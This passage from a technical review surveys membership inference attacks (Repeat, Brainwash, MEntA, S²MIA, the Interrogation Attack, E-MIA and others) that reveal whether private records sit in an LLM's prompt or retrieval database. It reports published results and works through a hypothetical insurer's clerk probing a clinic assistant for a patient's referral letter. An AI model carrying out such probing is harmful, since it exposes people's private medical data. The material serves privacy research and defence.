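Their example of excessive similarity concerns a study of flame-retardant chemicals and the age at which girls begin to menstruate. The system replied that its excerpts lacked enough detail about which of the chemicals act like oestrogen. This sentence had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with the document, above the threshold of 0.7, although it reported none of the study's findings. The document was in the database, so the verdict based on cosine similarity was correct, but the reason for it was poor. To illustrate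 the opposite error, they suppose that a document gives a dose as "500mg twice daily" and the answer gives it as "1g per day". The daily amounts are the same, but the similarity could fall below 0.4.

Their remedy, MEntA, tests entailment, which means asking whether one text logically follows from another. It works as follows:

1. The attacker writes five questions about different parts of the document and puts a short summary before each, to help the system retrieve it.
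2. The attacker splits each answer into single sentences.
3. A separate language model estimates, for each sentence, the probability that the document entails it, contradicts it or does neither.
4. A question earns one point if entailment is the most probable of the three for at least one sentence in the answer. It loses a point if the answer contains a refusal or an "I don't know".
5. The document's score is the average over the questions, and the attacker compares it with a threshold.

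The test gives the right result for the two replies about Ines Vale. "Has fallen four times since March" entails "has had four falls since March" and doesn't entail "has fallen three times since May". Embeddings are weak at this kind of distinction. Nguyen and colleagues checked both methods on scientific claims paired with evidence that supported or contradicted them. Entailment probabilities clearly separated the supported claims from the contradicted ones, but the similarity scores for the two groups overlapped substantially.

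MEntA had the highest AUC in 11 of 12 combinations of model and document collection, with a maximum of 0.991. In that best case, it caught 91% of members at an FPR of 1%. When the researchers kept the questions but switched off retrieval, the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.52. This control is valuable because the questions contain a summary of the document, and a model could have raised the score by restating it.

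The researchers also replaced entailment with cosine similarity and kept the rest of the attack the same. Entailment did better with all four models. The comparison may somewhat overstate entailment's advantage, since they fixed the cosine threshold at 0.7 instead of tuning it.

It is less clear how much scoring by entailment would help with a repeat attack. MEntA uses questions, and the answers usually reword their source. A continuation is more likely to copy its source, and then counting shared words works well. Scoring by entailment can also give credit too easily. The letter entails "Ines Vale has had falls", but a model could guess that about almost any patient at this clinic, and one such sentence is enough to earn the point under MEntA's rule.

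### Comparing with a model that lacks the private text

A letter made of stock phrases may score 0.88 whether or not it is in the prompt, while an unusual letter may reach that score only if the model is copying. Calibration corrects for this by comparing each record's score with the score it would have if it were not in the prompt.

For training data, Carlini and colleagues describe the problem as choosing between two worlds, one in which the model's training included the record and one in which it didn't. The best possible test uses the ratio

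Λ = P(observed model | record included) / P(observed model | record left out).

Nobody can calculate those probabilities directly, so Carlini and colleagues train many models with and without the record. They fit a bell curve to the losses from each group and check under which curve the attacked model's loss is more likely.

When the text is in a prompt, an attacker could measure scores with and without it, without training a model. The clerk, who already has the letter, could write a prompt containing four invented referral letters, send the prefix to the same commercial model several times, then replace one of the invented letters with the real one and repeat. Suppose Ines Vale's letter scores about 0.60 when it is absent and 0.93 when it is present. A score of 0.94 from the clinic's assistant would then be convincing evidence that the letter is in its context. If a letter full of stock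 phrases scores 0.86 when absent and 0.90 when present, a score of 0.88 would be almost no evidence either way.

The invented letters matter because they reproduce the overlap that comes from the subject. A reference model with an empty prompt would remove only the overlap that comes from training. The comparison is still imperfect because the clerk has to guess which model the clinic uses and the hidden instructions it gives that model.

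*DCMI* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to calibrate without a second system. In RAG, retrieved documents that merely resemble the target can mislead the attacker. They may contain enough information for the model to answer well about a document that isn't there, or they may make its answer worse about one that is. An existing attack's scores clearly separated members from non-members when the system retrieved one document, but overlapped considerably when it retrieved four.

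Their attack asks the system whether a passage is correct, changes a few words, and asks again. If q is the original query and q′ the altered one, the calibrated score is

P("Yes" | q) − P("Yes" | q′).

A document that exactly matches the passage supports the original much more strongly than the altered version, but one that is only similar supports both about equally, so its effect mostly cancels out. Gao and colleagues report that this step improved their attack's performance by 7%.

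A repeat attack could use the same idea by sending the true prefix, then the same prefix with a word or two changed. Copying depends on matching tokens, so the similarity should drop if the letter is in the context and stay about the same if the model is only guessing. The change would have to be large enough to interrupt the copying, and the clerk would have to compare generated texts instead of probabilities.

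### Scoring many completions of one prefix

An attacker who asks for several completions has several scores to combine. The training-data attack in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* generated 50 or 100 completions from each prefix and scored each one against the unseen part of the text.

Their main score, coverage, is the share of the reference's words that fall in runs of at least L words also found in the completion. With L = 2, the completion "has had four falls since March" covers only "since March", two of the six words in Ines Vale's reference. Coverage generally did better than the length of the longest shared passage, probably because it counts several separate matches and adjusts for the length of the text.

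An attacker can combine the scores by taking their maximum, minimum, mean or median. The researchers favour the maximum in principle because they consider a model unlikely to reproduce a text it has never seen. That is reasonable for a long and unusual passage, but with a routine letter, repeated attempts give a non-member more chances to exceed the threshold by luck. If each completion has a 1% chance of doing so and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. An attacker who takes the maximum therefore has to set the threshold using the same number of attempts on known non-members.

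The results also show how much the choice of non-members matters. On a test that compared Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after March 2024, coverage had an AUC of 0.84 for GPT-4. The AUC fell to 0.57 on a harder test, where the members and non-members were old and new versions of the same article summaries. In the easier test, the two groups differed in subject and date, so part of the high score may have come from those differences rather than memorisation. An experiment on prompts would have the same flaw if its non-members came from a different clinic or decade than its members.

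### Whether a match proves that the record was there

A word-for-word completion can wrongly suggest that a model was trained on an exact copy of the passage. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and collected about 150,000 passages of 50 tokens that it could complete exactly from the first 25. They deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete about 40% of them.

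The researchers then searched the training data for texts close to a random selection of these passages, and found near-duplicates for each one. A filter for exact copies misses, for example, a quotation with different punctuation. A stricter filter, which removed anything that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, cut the figure to about 1%. The remaining passages were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with a different model and notes that many of the passages this model had memorised were software licences and other boilerplate.

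Liu and colleagues also produced the effect on purpose. They took recent texts that the models couldn't have seen and created up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, for instance by replacing half the tokens at random. After brief further training on those copies, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete one of the originals word for word.

The 40% figure doesn't apply to prompts. It describes passages that researchers selected because a model could complete them, from a collection of 33.6 billion tokens with many near-duplicates. Four letters are much less likely to contain accidental copies, and the clinic can settle any dispute by reading its own prompt.

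The underlying problem still applies to text in a prompt. A match shows that the model got the wording from somewhere, but the source could be a near-duplicate of the clerk's letter. The family doctor may have sent a second referral that repeats most of the first, or a colleague's letter may quote it. If only the near-duplicate is in the prompt, the clerk's copy is a non-member by the strict definition, and the match would count as a false positive in an experiment. The difference hardly matters for Ines Vale, because a letter about her is in the prompt either way and the insurer can draw the same conclusion about her diagnosis.

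Stock wording is a more serious source of error, because the model may complete it even when the prompt contains nothing about the patient. A patient auditing the clinic would do better to test a passage that only her doctor could have written, and to show that the same model fails to complete it without the clinic's prompt.

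## What decides success against a fixed prompt

Wen and colleagues made the first measurements of the repeat attack, using prompts whose demonstrations stayed the same for every user. The attack worked on all four models they tested, but how well it worked depended on the model, the number of demonstrations and perhaps the target record's position among them.

### The experiment

The models were GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), LLaMA and Vicuna (7 billion each), and GPT-3.5, which the researchers queried through OpenAI's commercial service. The records came from three public datasets for testing text classification. AGNews contains news items on four topics, TREC contains questions with six types of answer, and DBPedia contains encyclopedia entries in 14 classes.

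The researchers removed duplicates from each dataset and split it into two parts. In each of the 500 runs, they built a new prompt from records in the first part, took the member from that prompt and drew the non-member at random from the second part. They used many prompts because a single prompt holds too few members to give a reliable average.

These records are a poor substitute for referral letters. With a three-word prefix, the TREC question "When was Ozzy Osbourne born?" leaves two words, which a model could supply without having the question in its prompt. A letter has much more text to copy, but also many more details the model couldn't guess. The non-members in the experiment were probably easier to reject than they would be at the clinic, because two random news items seldom have much in common, whereas the clinic's letters all describe people with symptoms of the same disease.

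### The attacks compared with Repeat

Wen and colleagues compared Repeat with three other attacks.

| Attack | What the attacker sends | What counts as a sign of membership |
|---|---|---|
| GAP | The whole record | The model gives the correct label |
| Inquiry | The whole record, with a question about whether the model has seen it | The model answers yes |
| Repeat | The first three words | The completion closely matches the record |
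| Brainwash | The whole record with a wrong label, again and again | The model takes many repetitions to adopt the wrong label |

GAP is a baseline, borrowed from research on image classifiers. Its true-positive rate is the model's accuracy on members, and its false-positive rate is the model's accuracy on non-members. Its advantage is therefore

advantage of GAP = accuracy on members − accuracy on non-members.

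A model that sorts unfamiliar news items almost perfectly leaves GAP nothing to detect, even if it could recite its whole prompt.

Brainwash measures the model's confidence indirectly. The researchers tried several wrong labels for each record and averaged the number of repetitions needed. A threshold of three to four repetitions worked for most models and datasets.

GAP and Brainwash require the attacker to know the record's correct label. A news item's label is easy to work out, but the "label" in the clinic's prompt is a specialist's summary, which the insurer's clerk has never seen. For Repeat and Inquiry, the attacker needs only the letter.

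### Results by model

With one demonstration in the prompt, Repeat and Brainwash performed well on every model. Brainwash was strongest on LLaMA and Vicuna, where its advantage was close to 100% in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. On GPT2-XL and GPT-3.5, Repeat usually did better than Brainwash. Wen and colleagues don't explain why the two groups of models differ.

The simpler attacks were less dependable. Inquiry reached an advantage of 75.0% on LLaMA with AGNews, and GAP's best result was 54.4%, on GPT2-XL with DBPedia. On GPT-3.5 both were close to guessing, in GAP's case because the model also labelled the non-members correctly. The researchers report that their stronger attacks reached an advantage of over 60% against the same model on TREC, which means a correct verdict at least 80% of the time on a balanced test.

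Repeat and Brainwash were only slightly weaker on GPT-3.5, although it was the most capable of the four models.

All three datasets are common benchmarks, so the models may have seen some of the records in training. The researchers designed the fine-tuning test on LLaMA to measure this problem. Memorised entries made Brainwash less accurate, and even for non-members, the fine-tuned model needed more repetitions of a wrong label before it gave that label. The researchers regard this as an extreme case and expect their attacks to work better on text that a model has never seen. The test did not measure how much memorisation would weaken Repeat.

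### Combining Repeat with Brainwash

Since neither attack was best everywhere, Wen and colleagues built a hybrid. For each record, they ran both attacks and gave a small neural network the similarity score from Repeat and the average number of repetitions from Brainwash. The network estimated the probability that the record was a member. It needed only 100 training examples, but these had to resemble the demonstrations in the prompt. The clerk would have to collect similar referral letters.

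The hybrid usually matched or beat the better of the two attacks it combines. In one test on GPT2-XL, Brainwash had an advantage of 67.8%, Repeat 73.0% and the hybrid 81.2%. These correspond to accuracies of about 84%, 86.5% and 91%, so the hybrid made roughly 30% fewer errors than Repeat alone. It could improve this much only if the two attacks often fail on different records.

The hybrid's results followed those of Repeat when the attacker tolerated many false positives, and those of Brainwash at low false-positive rates. An attacker who wants to be nearly certain of a positive result would therefore benefit more from the Brainwash half, at least in that experiment.

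The clerk would have trouble using that half because the assistant writes summaries, so it has no short wrong label to adopt. Kulkarni and colleagues add that Brainwash is poorly suited to long texts, because repeated copies of the record can exceed a model's input limit.

An attacker without labels can still combine several measurements. One way is to extend the test with altered prefixes. The attacker sends several versions of the prefix, each with a word replaced by a synonym, and gives a classifier the differences in similarity, shared phrases and perplexity. The clerk would have to compute the perplexity with a separate model or leave it out.

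### The number of demonstrations

Most operators use more than one demonstration, so the researchers tested one to six on TREC. Repeat and Brainwash were most successful with one and gradually weakened as the number grew. GAP and Inquiry showed no clear trend.

Wen and colleagues attacked the first demonstration in one set of tests and the last in another, which helps separate the effect of other records from the effect of distance. Adding demonstrations before the last one does not change its distance from the attacker's message, but Repeat still became weaker, so the presence of other records must matter in itself. Adding demonstrations after the first one also pushes it further from the attacker's message. Repeat weakened faster in that case, which suggests that distance, or the text in between, has an effect of its own.

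The researchers think later demonstrations may overwrite what the model learned from the first. Another plausible cause is that records with similar openings compete with each other, which becomes more likely as the prompt fills up.

With six demonstrations and the target first, Repeat had an advantage of 27.6% on GPT-3.5, which means it was right about 64% of the time on a balanced test. It is much less useful when few candidates are members. Suppose the thief has stolen letters about 400 of the clinic's patients, four of which are in the prompt, and sets a threshold with a false-positive rate of 10%. An advantage of 27.6% then means a true-positive rate of 37.6%. Only about 4% of the patients flagged would have a letter in the prompt, compared with 79% if half the candidates were members.

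Kulkarni and colleagues make a related objection to experiments with randomly chosen demonstrations. When an operator draws a few examples from a large collection, any particular record is unlikely to be in the prompt. The objection applies less to the insurer's clerk, who has one letter and may have other reasons to suspect that the clinic used it.

The decline with more demonstrations may be smaller on models that handle long inputs better. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues gave the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 up to 16 TREC demonstrations. With all 16, Brainwash still had an advantage of 58.2% against the last demonstration and 45.6% against the first. This version was more vulnerable with many demonstrations than the June 2023 version used in the main experiments. The researchers attribute the difference to the newer version's better memory for long contexts.

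That appendix includes no results for Repeat. Sixteen short questions also total only a few hundred words, fewer than some referral letters, so the test is weak evidence about prompts that hold several pages of clinical text.

### Position in the prompt

The researchers isolated the effect of position by keeping the number of demonstrations at six and attacking each in turn. Demonstrations in the middle sometimes leaked least. On GPT-3.5, Repeat's advantage fell from 27.6% for the first demonstration to 21.6% for the third. On LLaMA, Brainwash succeeded most against the last demonstration, then the first, and least against the third.

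Earlier research found that models use information at the beginning and end of a long input better than information in the middle. Wen and colleagues see the same pattern here, but the evidence for Repeat is thin. With 500 members and 500 non-members at each position, and assuming independent runs, the standard error of the difference between two such advantages is about 4.3 percentage points, so a gap of six points could easily be chance. The researchers also note that Anthropic had questioned the earlier findings on long inputs, because the results may depend on how the prompt is worded.

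Wen and colleagues suggest that operators might put their most valuable demonstrations in the middle of the prompt, though this may make the answers worse. This is reasonable if one record is much more sensitive than the rest. It wouldn't help the Huntington's clinic much, because all four letters are about patients, and moving Ines Vale's letter away from the end would put another patient's letter there.

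### Successive versions of GPT-3.5

Wen and colleagues ran all their attacks on four versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released between March 2023 and January 2024. With one TREC demonstration, Inquiry and Brainwash became weaker on newer versions, then recovered on the last. Repeat was more successful on the recent versions, and GAP hardly changed.

Results were similar for prompts with six demonstrations. The oldest version was the most vulnerable to Inquiry and Brainwash but much less vulnerable to Repeat than the later versions, whether the target came first or last. In a further test on DBPedia with the three versions still available, again none was consistently the safest.

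The researchers suspect that protecting a model against one attack exposes it to another. They conclude that operators can't rely on the developer's safety training alone and should add defences such as instructions, rewriting of replies and differential privacy. But a simpler explanation would also fit the results for Repeat. If each version was better than the last at using its context, it would also have been better at copying from it, whatever OpenAI did about security. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart, because OpenAI doesn't publish what it changed between versions.

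All of these models are now obsolete, and there appears to be no published test of Repeat on a model released in 2025 or 2026. Kulkarni and colleagues tested the attack in their 2026 paper, but only on small Gemma and Pythia models from 2023 and 2024. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* reports that newer models such as GPT-4o resist its completion attack better than older ones. But that attack targets training data, and a model can become less likely to recite its training data while getting better at copying from its prompt.

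Current models find and reproduce details in long inputs more reliably than GPT-3.5, which may make them more vulnerable. But training may have taught them to withhold text from a hidden prompt, which could make them less vulnerable. The results from 2023 and 2024 can't show which effect is larger.

### Prompts that hold users' histories

The closest evidence from newer models concerns recommender systems, which suggest films or products based on what people have watched or bought. In *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied systems whose prompts include real users' data as examples. Each example contains a user, items from that user's history and a list of recommended items. The attacker knows the victim's history and wants to find out whether it is in the prompt.

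In an initial study, the researchers tried four attacks. In direct inquiry, the attacker asks the model whether it has seen the user. The contrast attack adds a contrasting item to that question. In the poisoning attack, the attacker submits the victim's history with some items replaced by very different ones, then checks whether the recommendations still resemble the real history. In the hallucination attack, the attacker counts recommended items that don't exist, on the theory that a model recommends fewer of them for a user in its prompt.

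They ran 100 trials, each with one member and one non-member, and measured the F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of members correctly flagged, FP the number of non-members wrongly flagged and FN the number of members missed. A perfect attack scores 1. Guessing is harder to recognise in this score than in the advantage, because an attacker who flags everyone in a balanced test scores 200/300, or 0.67. The table gives the results for film histories.

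| Model | Direct inquiry | Contrast | Poisoning | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.995 | 0.67 |

By this standard, the hallucination attack failed, and the contrast attack was useful mainly on GPT-OSS. The poisoning scores are probably somewhat optimistic because He and colleagues report the best threshold for each combination of model and dataset, while a real attacker would have to choose one in advance. Even an attack that raises no false alarms on 100 non-members could have a false-positive rate of up to about 3%.

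Direct inquiry succeeded even though it had failed on GPT-3.5. The prompts may have made it easier by including users' names, which give a model something simple to look up. He and colleagues propose removing the names or replacing them with random identifiers as a defence. When they asked about a single item in a user's history instead of the user, Llama 3 scored only 0.47 on beauty products. They also acknowledge that operators can detect and block such blunt questions.

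The factors that affected success in Wen and colleagues' experiments had less consistent effects in those of He and colleagues. More demonstrations weakened user-level direct inquiry or made no difference, except on GPT-OSS, where the attack improved. Placing the victim first or last had no clear effect. He and colleagues didn't test the middle positions in that comparison, so the result doesn't contradict the pattern Wen and colleagues saw.

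A revised version of the study replaces these attacks with two that look more like ordinary use. One of them, ItemMem, is close to a repeat attack, with the victim's history as the prefix and the list of recommendations as the completion. The attacker sends the history with a normal request for recommendations, then counts how many of the returned items match the recommendations the attacker already knows for the victim. If the count exceeds a threshold, the attacker concludes that the victim is in the prompt.

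The other, RecInertia, develops the poisoning attack. The attacker requests recommendations for a user's real history and an altered one, then compares the embeddings of the two lists. If the user is in the prompt, the list should change less. Replacing more items doesn't always make the attack stronger, perhaps because a heavily altered history makes the model ignore the demonstration.

He et al. tested both attacks on six models, including Llama 4 and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, both from 2025, and found them effective. Instructions not to disclose private text and a second model that checked the recommendations for copying reduced the leak in only a few cases.

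ItemMem has a problem similar to the one with stock phrases. Any competent system would make the same suggestions to many people who watched the same popular films, so several matches may prove nothing unless the titles are obscure.

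## When the known text also retrieves the private record

Suppose the clinic drops its fixed prompt and has the assistant retrieve letters from an archive of 5,000 for each request. The clerk's prefix must now retrieve Ines Vale's letter from the archive and then get the model to continue it.

### Fetching a record on demand

If the clinic instead chose k demonstrations at random from N letters for each request, each letter would have a k/N chance of being in the context. For four letters out of 5,000, that is 0.08%, or one request in 1,250. Kulkarni and colleagues used one demonstration per prompt and collections of about 4,600 to 18,900 records, so the chance under random selection would have been even lower. They consider random selection unrealistic because a model may perform no better with unrelated examples than with none.

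An attack can only detect a letter that reaches the context. Let r be the chance that a letter in the archive does so, and let TPR and FPR describe how well the attack works once it has. If an archived letter that stays out of the context scores like any non-member, then

overall advantage = r × (TPR − FPR).

With random selection, even a perfect attack on the clinic would have an advantage of 0.0008 per request. The clerk could keep asking, but each extra request would add another chance of a false alarm.

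Retrieval can bring r close to 1. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested retrieval on three collections of scientific and medical documents, the largest containing about 116,000 documents. When the attacker sent the first half of a document in the database, the retriever returned that document between 94.8% and 99.8% of the time.

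Half a document is a much better search key than a few words. "Retired piano tuner" might be enough to find one letter among 5,000, but "Thank you for seeing" would match most of the archive. Many systems also cut documents into pieces and retrieve each piece separately. The piece that matches the opening may end before the part the clerk wants to test, leaving the model nothing to copy.

The meaning of the answer changes too. When a fixed prompt held four letters, the clerk could learn very little about a patient from a "no". If the archive holds the letters of everyone the clinic went on to treat, a reliable "no" suggests that Ines Vale was not treated there. But if it holds every referral, the clerk doesn't learn much from either answer, because the letter already shows that her doctor referred her. The archive can also change from day to day, so a verdict applies only to the time of the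 test. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a knowledge base as a more dynamic target than training data.

### S²MIA and its re-tests

Anderson, Amit and Goldsteen described the first membership attack designed for RAG in *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (2024). The attacker asks the system whether a text is in its context. When Naseh and colleagues re-tested the attack, it was 73% to 81% accurate on Llama 3.1 8B but only 52% to 55% accurate on three other models.

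Li and colleagues designed S²MIA to avoid depending on a model's yes-or-no answer. The attacker splits the target record into a query and a remainder, sends the query, and checks how closely the output resembles the record. If the record is in the database, the query retrieves it, which puts the remainder in the model's context.

This attack uses the same idea as a repeat attack, but the records came from two question-and-answer datasets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Each query was a whole question and the rest of the record was its answer, so the model had to answer the question instead of continuing a sentence. The attack also uses perplexity, which the clerk can't measure.

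S²MIA has two variants. S²MIA-T applies a threshold to each of the two measurements, similarity and perplexity. The attacker sets the thresholds by changing one at a time and keeping the pair that works best on labelled examples. S²MIA-M gives both measurements to a trained classifier. Li and colleagues put 80% of each dataset in the database and had the system retrieve five records per query. The table gives the AUCs.

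| Model | Natural Questions, T | Natural Questions, M | TriviaQA, T | TriviaQA, M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.892 | 0.878 | 0.885 | 0.871 |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 0.877 | 0.893 | 0.765 | 0.794 |
| Vicuna | 0.874 | 0.867 | 0.772 | 0.801 |
| Alpaca | 0.881 | 0.863 | 0.869 | 0.798 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.884 | 0.881 | 0.856 | 0.837 |

Four older attacks, designed to detect training data, scored between 0.485 and 0.576 on the same systems. This is close to guessing, as expected, since none of the models had trained on the database. The direct question was more competitive. On TriviaQA, it did slightly better than S²MIA-T against two of the five models, though S²MIA-M beat it on both.

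S²MIA scored lower when another group rebuilt it. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the version with a classifier and changed one part of the system at a time. Their standard set-up used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and a version of Natural Questions. The attack scored 0.662 there, compared with 0.878 for the original attack on a similar combination.

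The choice of dataset made the largest difference. The AUC was 0.577 on TriviaQA, 0.858 on HotpotQA and 0.895 on SQuAD. HotpotQA questions require combining several documents, and SQuAD questions are about particular Wikipedia passages. Makhlouf and colleagues don't explain the order. The TriviaQA score may be low because a model can answer many trivia questions from memory, so its answers look similar whether or not the record is in the database. Answers about a private letter should depend more on whether the letter is in the database, as with the SQuAD passages.

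Their result for database size is harder to interpret. The AUC rose from 0.478 with a tenth of the records to 0.690 with all of them, although more records compete with the target in a larger database. They suggest that more records supply a richer context. But the standard set-up appears once in each of their six experiments, and its AUC varies from 0.620 to 0.690. Noise could therefore explain differences of a few hundredths, including the whole effect of prompt style (0.570 to 0.624) and much of the effect of the retriever's embedding model (0.650 to 0.734). The rise with database size is too large to dismiss as noise, but it comes from a single dataset.

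Several later papers also ran S²MIA without token probabilities, the version the clerk could use. Their results differ widely, even for the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same collection of medical documents. Nguyen and colleagues report an AUC of 0.515, Naseh and colleagues report 0.753, and *E-MIA* (Guan, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.802. The systems used different retrievers, and Naseh and colleagues' system also reworded each query before searching. Because the set-ups vary so much, two attacks can be compared fairly only when the same researchers ran both on the same system.

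### Repeat against a service that picks similar examples

The best evidence on the repeat attack itself comes from Kulkarni and colleagues. They studied a service that answers questions about a passage the user supplies. Each private record consists of a passage, a question and an answer. The server finds the record whose passage is closest in meaning to the user's and places it in the prompt as a demonstration.

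The experiments used three datasets: SQuAD, NewsQA (CNN articles) and SQuADShifts (text from Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon reviews). Each test record went through the attack twice, once with it in the private collection and once without, so members and non-members couldn't differ in subject or date.

The researchers also considered an attacker who lacked the original wording. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to paraphrase the passages by switching sentences between active and passive voice and replacing words with synonyms. The table compares Repeat's performance when the attacker had the exact passage with its performance when the attacker had only the paraphrase.

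| Model and dataset | AUC, exact | AUC, paraphrased | TPR at 1% FPR, exact | TPR at 1% FPR, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, SQuAD | 0.832 | 0.722 | 61.6% | 34.6% |
| Pythia-1.4B, SQuADShifts | 0.863 | 0.622 | 66.4% | 17.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B, NewsQA | 0.979 | 0.552 | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| Gemma 2B, SQuAD | 0.761 | 0.673 | 11.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 2B, SQuADShifts | 0.779 | 0.564 | 13.4% | 9.0% |
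| Gemma 2B, NewsQA | 0.797 | 0.619 | 6.0% | 6.6% |

The attack on Pythia was close to perfect with the exact text of a news article but little better than guessing with a paraphrase of it.

Gemma was less vulnerable than Pythia even to exact text, at least when the attacker can tolerate few false alarms. Pythia is a plain text predictor, while this version of Gemma was trained to follow instructions. That may be why Pythia continues a passage more readily, although the two models also differ in other ways. On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma, paraphrased text gave an AUC between 0.54 and 0.57, and the attack caught at most 2.6% of members at an FPR of 1%. The published results for the 7-billion-parameter model don't include exact text, so it is unclear how much of the attack's weakness is due to the model and how much to the paraphrasing.

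### Two attacks built from many short answers

For services that cap the length of replies, Kulkarni and colleagues designed two attacks that need only short answers, but many of them.

The first estimates the target model's loss on the record, which the attacker can't observe directly:

1. Send the first i words of the passage, for many values of i, and ask for a single token each time.
2. Compare each guess with the word that really comes next, using embeddings.
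3. Run a small reference model at home with its own retrieval system, and do the same with it. Here the attacker can also see the probability of each correct word.
4. Use the reference model's results to learn how the similarity of a guess relates to the probability of the correct word.
5. Apply that relationship to the target model's guesses, and average the estimated losses. The average is the membership score.

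Their second attack needs no reference model. The attacker sends the first i words of the passage together with the question from the record, whose correct answer a they already know. If the answer that comes back is Pᵢ, the score is

ℓ = Σ f(Pᵢ, a) × 1/i,

where f is the similarity between the two answers and the sum runs over all the prefixes tried. Early answers count most. Suppose the clerk sends only "Retired piano tuner" and asks how many times the patient has fallen. The answer "four" adds about 1/3 to the score, because the model could hardly have known it without the letter. Once the prefix is eight words long, it includes the word "four", and a correct answer proves nothing. The attacker can strengthen the test by moving the relevant sentence to the end of the passage.

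The researchers believe this approach could extend to summaries like those the clinic's assistant writes. The clerk would submit the first line of the letter as if it were the whole letter. If the summary mentioned dropped cups, the clerk would know that the assistant had seen the rest of the letter.

With paraphrased text, the reference-model attack usually had the highest AUC. On SQuADShifts with Pythia, it reached 0.876 with all prefixes, compared with 0.711 for the second attack and 0.622 for Repeat. Its AUC also stayed high on the larger Gemma, between 0.81 and 0.90.

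Repeat remained competitive at low false-positive rates. At a false-positive rate of 1% in the same SQuADShifts test, it identified 17.4% of members, and the reference-model attack identified 18.2%. On SQuAD, Repeat identified 34.6% and the reference-model attack 18.1%. When the attacker had the exact text of the news articles, Repeat identified 92.5% of members on Pythia and the reference-model attack 14.8%. An attacker with a good copy of the text would therefore gain little from the more elaborate methods on a model that copies as readily as Pythia.

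Both new attacks may need one request per word of the record, so a 300-word letter could take 300 requests. Using only the first tenth of the prefixes would cut this to about 30. In the SQuADShifts test, this reduction had little effect on the reference-model attack (AUC 0.856) but lowered the second attack's AUC to 0.605.

### Why the exact wording matters

Suppose the clerk once read the letter and remembers it as being about "a woman who used to tune pianos". Those words may still retrieve the letter, since the retriever compares meanings. But the letter contains "piano tuner", not "tune pianos", and the attention heads that copy word for word depend on matching the latest tokens to an earlier occurrence. Without a match, the model has no obvious place to start copying, even though the letter is in its context.

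A paraphrase also makes the score less reliable. The clerk compares the completion with the rest of their own version, so even a perfect copy of the original letter won't match the clerk's wording. Using embeddings for the comparison reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and a score based on shared words would be affected more.

The third difficulty is retrieval. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that searching by meaning is likely to find a record even from a rephrased version. This is probably true of a whole passage, but their results suggest it is less true of a short opening. Their second attack doesn't ask the model to continue the text, and its question and answer stayed the same when they paraphrased the passage. Even so, with the first 10% of prefixes on SQuADShifts and Pythia, its AUC fell from 0.846 to 0.605. The simplest explanation is that the short paraphrased openings often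 retrieved a different record. The researchers don't report how often each prefix retrieved the right one, so readers can't check this directly.

These three effects probably combine in the repeat attack, which relies entirely on a short opening. They also help explain why the longest texts showed the biggest drop. The exact opening of a news article gives the model a long run of matching words to continue, and a paraphrase removes nearly all of them.

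The clerk could retrieve the private record much more easily with a photocopy of the known text than from memory. Small errors in the copy, such as those from scanning an old letter, should also make it less useful, though Kulkarni and colleagues tested only deliberate paraphrases.

### Asking about the record instead of continuing it

The prefix both retrieves the record and prompts the model to recite it. Later attacks on RAG mostly keep the retrieval but replace the recitation, since an attacker who can get the record into the context doesn't have to make the model repeat it.

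Naseh and colleagues' Interrogation Attack asks 30 yes-or-no questions about the document. One language model writes the questions and a short description of the subject, which goes before each question to help retrieval. Another reads the document and supplies the correct answers. With n questions, the membership score is

S = (number of correct answers − λ × number of "I don't know" replies) / n,

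where λ sets the penalty for not knowing. The penalty is useful because a system without the document often admits that it can't answer, and the researchers consider this stronger evidence of absence than a wrong answer. The whole test costs less than two cents per document.

In experiments with four models and three document collections, the Interrogation Attack had AUCs between 0.927 and 0.995, while S²MIA without probabilities had AUCs between 0.680 and 0.825. At a false positive rate of 1%, the Interrogation Attack identified between 26% and 91% of members, and S²MIA identified between 2% and 28%.

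The question-based attack didn't always perform best. Another attack blanks out words in the document and asks the system to fill them in, which is closer to completing a text. On Llama 3.1 8B with a collection of papers about COVID-19, the fill-in attack identified 47.8% of members at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, compared with 29.2% for the question-based attack.

The main weakness of yes-or-no questions is that a model may be able to answer them without the document. One of the researchers' examples is whether spherical robots characteristically have a sealed outer shell. The answer is in the document, but a model could also work it out from general knowledge.

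Guan and colleagues' attack, E-MIA, tries to ask only about details that are hard to guess, such as numbers, dates, names and exact definitions. It sets the system an exam of 28 questions of four kinds: filling in blanks, choosing one option, choosing two options, and true or false. The score out of 100 is

S = 100 × (0.312 × A_blank + 0.214 × A_single + 0.300 × A_multiple + 0.174 × A_true/false),

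where each A is the share of correct answers to that kind of question. The researchers chose the weights on separate data, giving more weight to the kinds that best separated members from non-members. The order makes sense. Pure guessing gets half of the true-or-false questions right, but finds the correct pair among five options only one time in ten, and it will hardly ever fill in a missing number.

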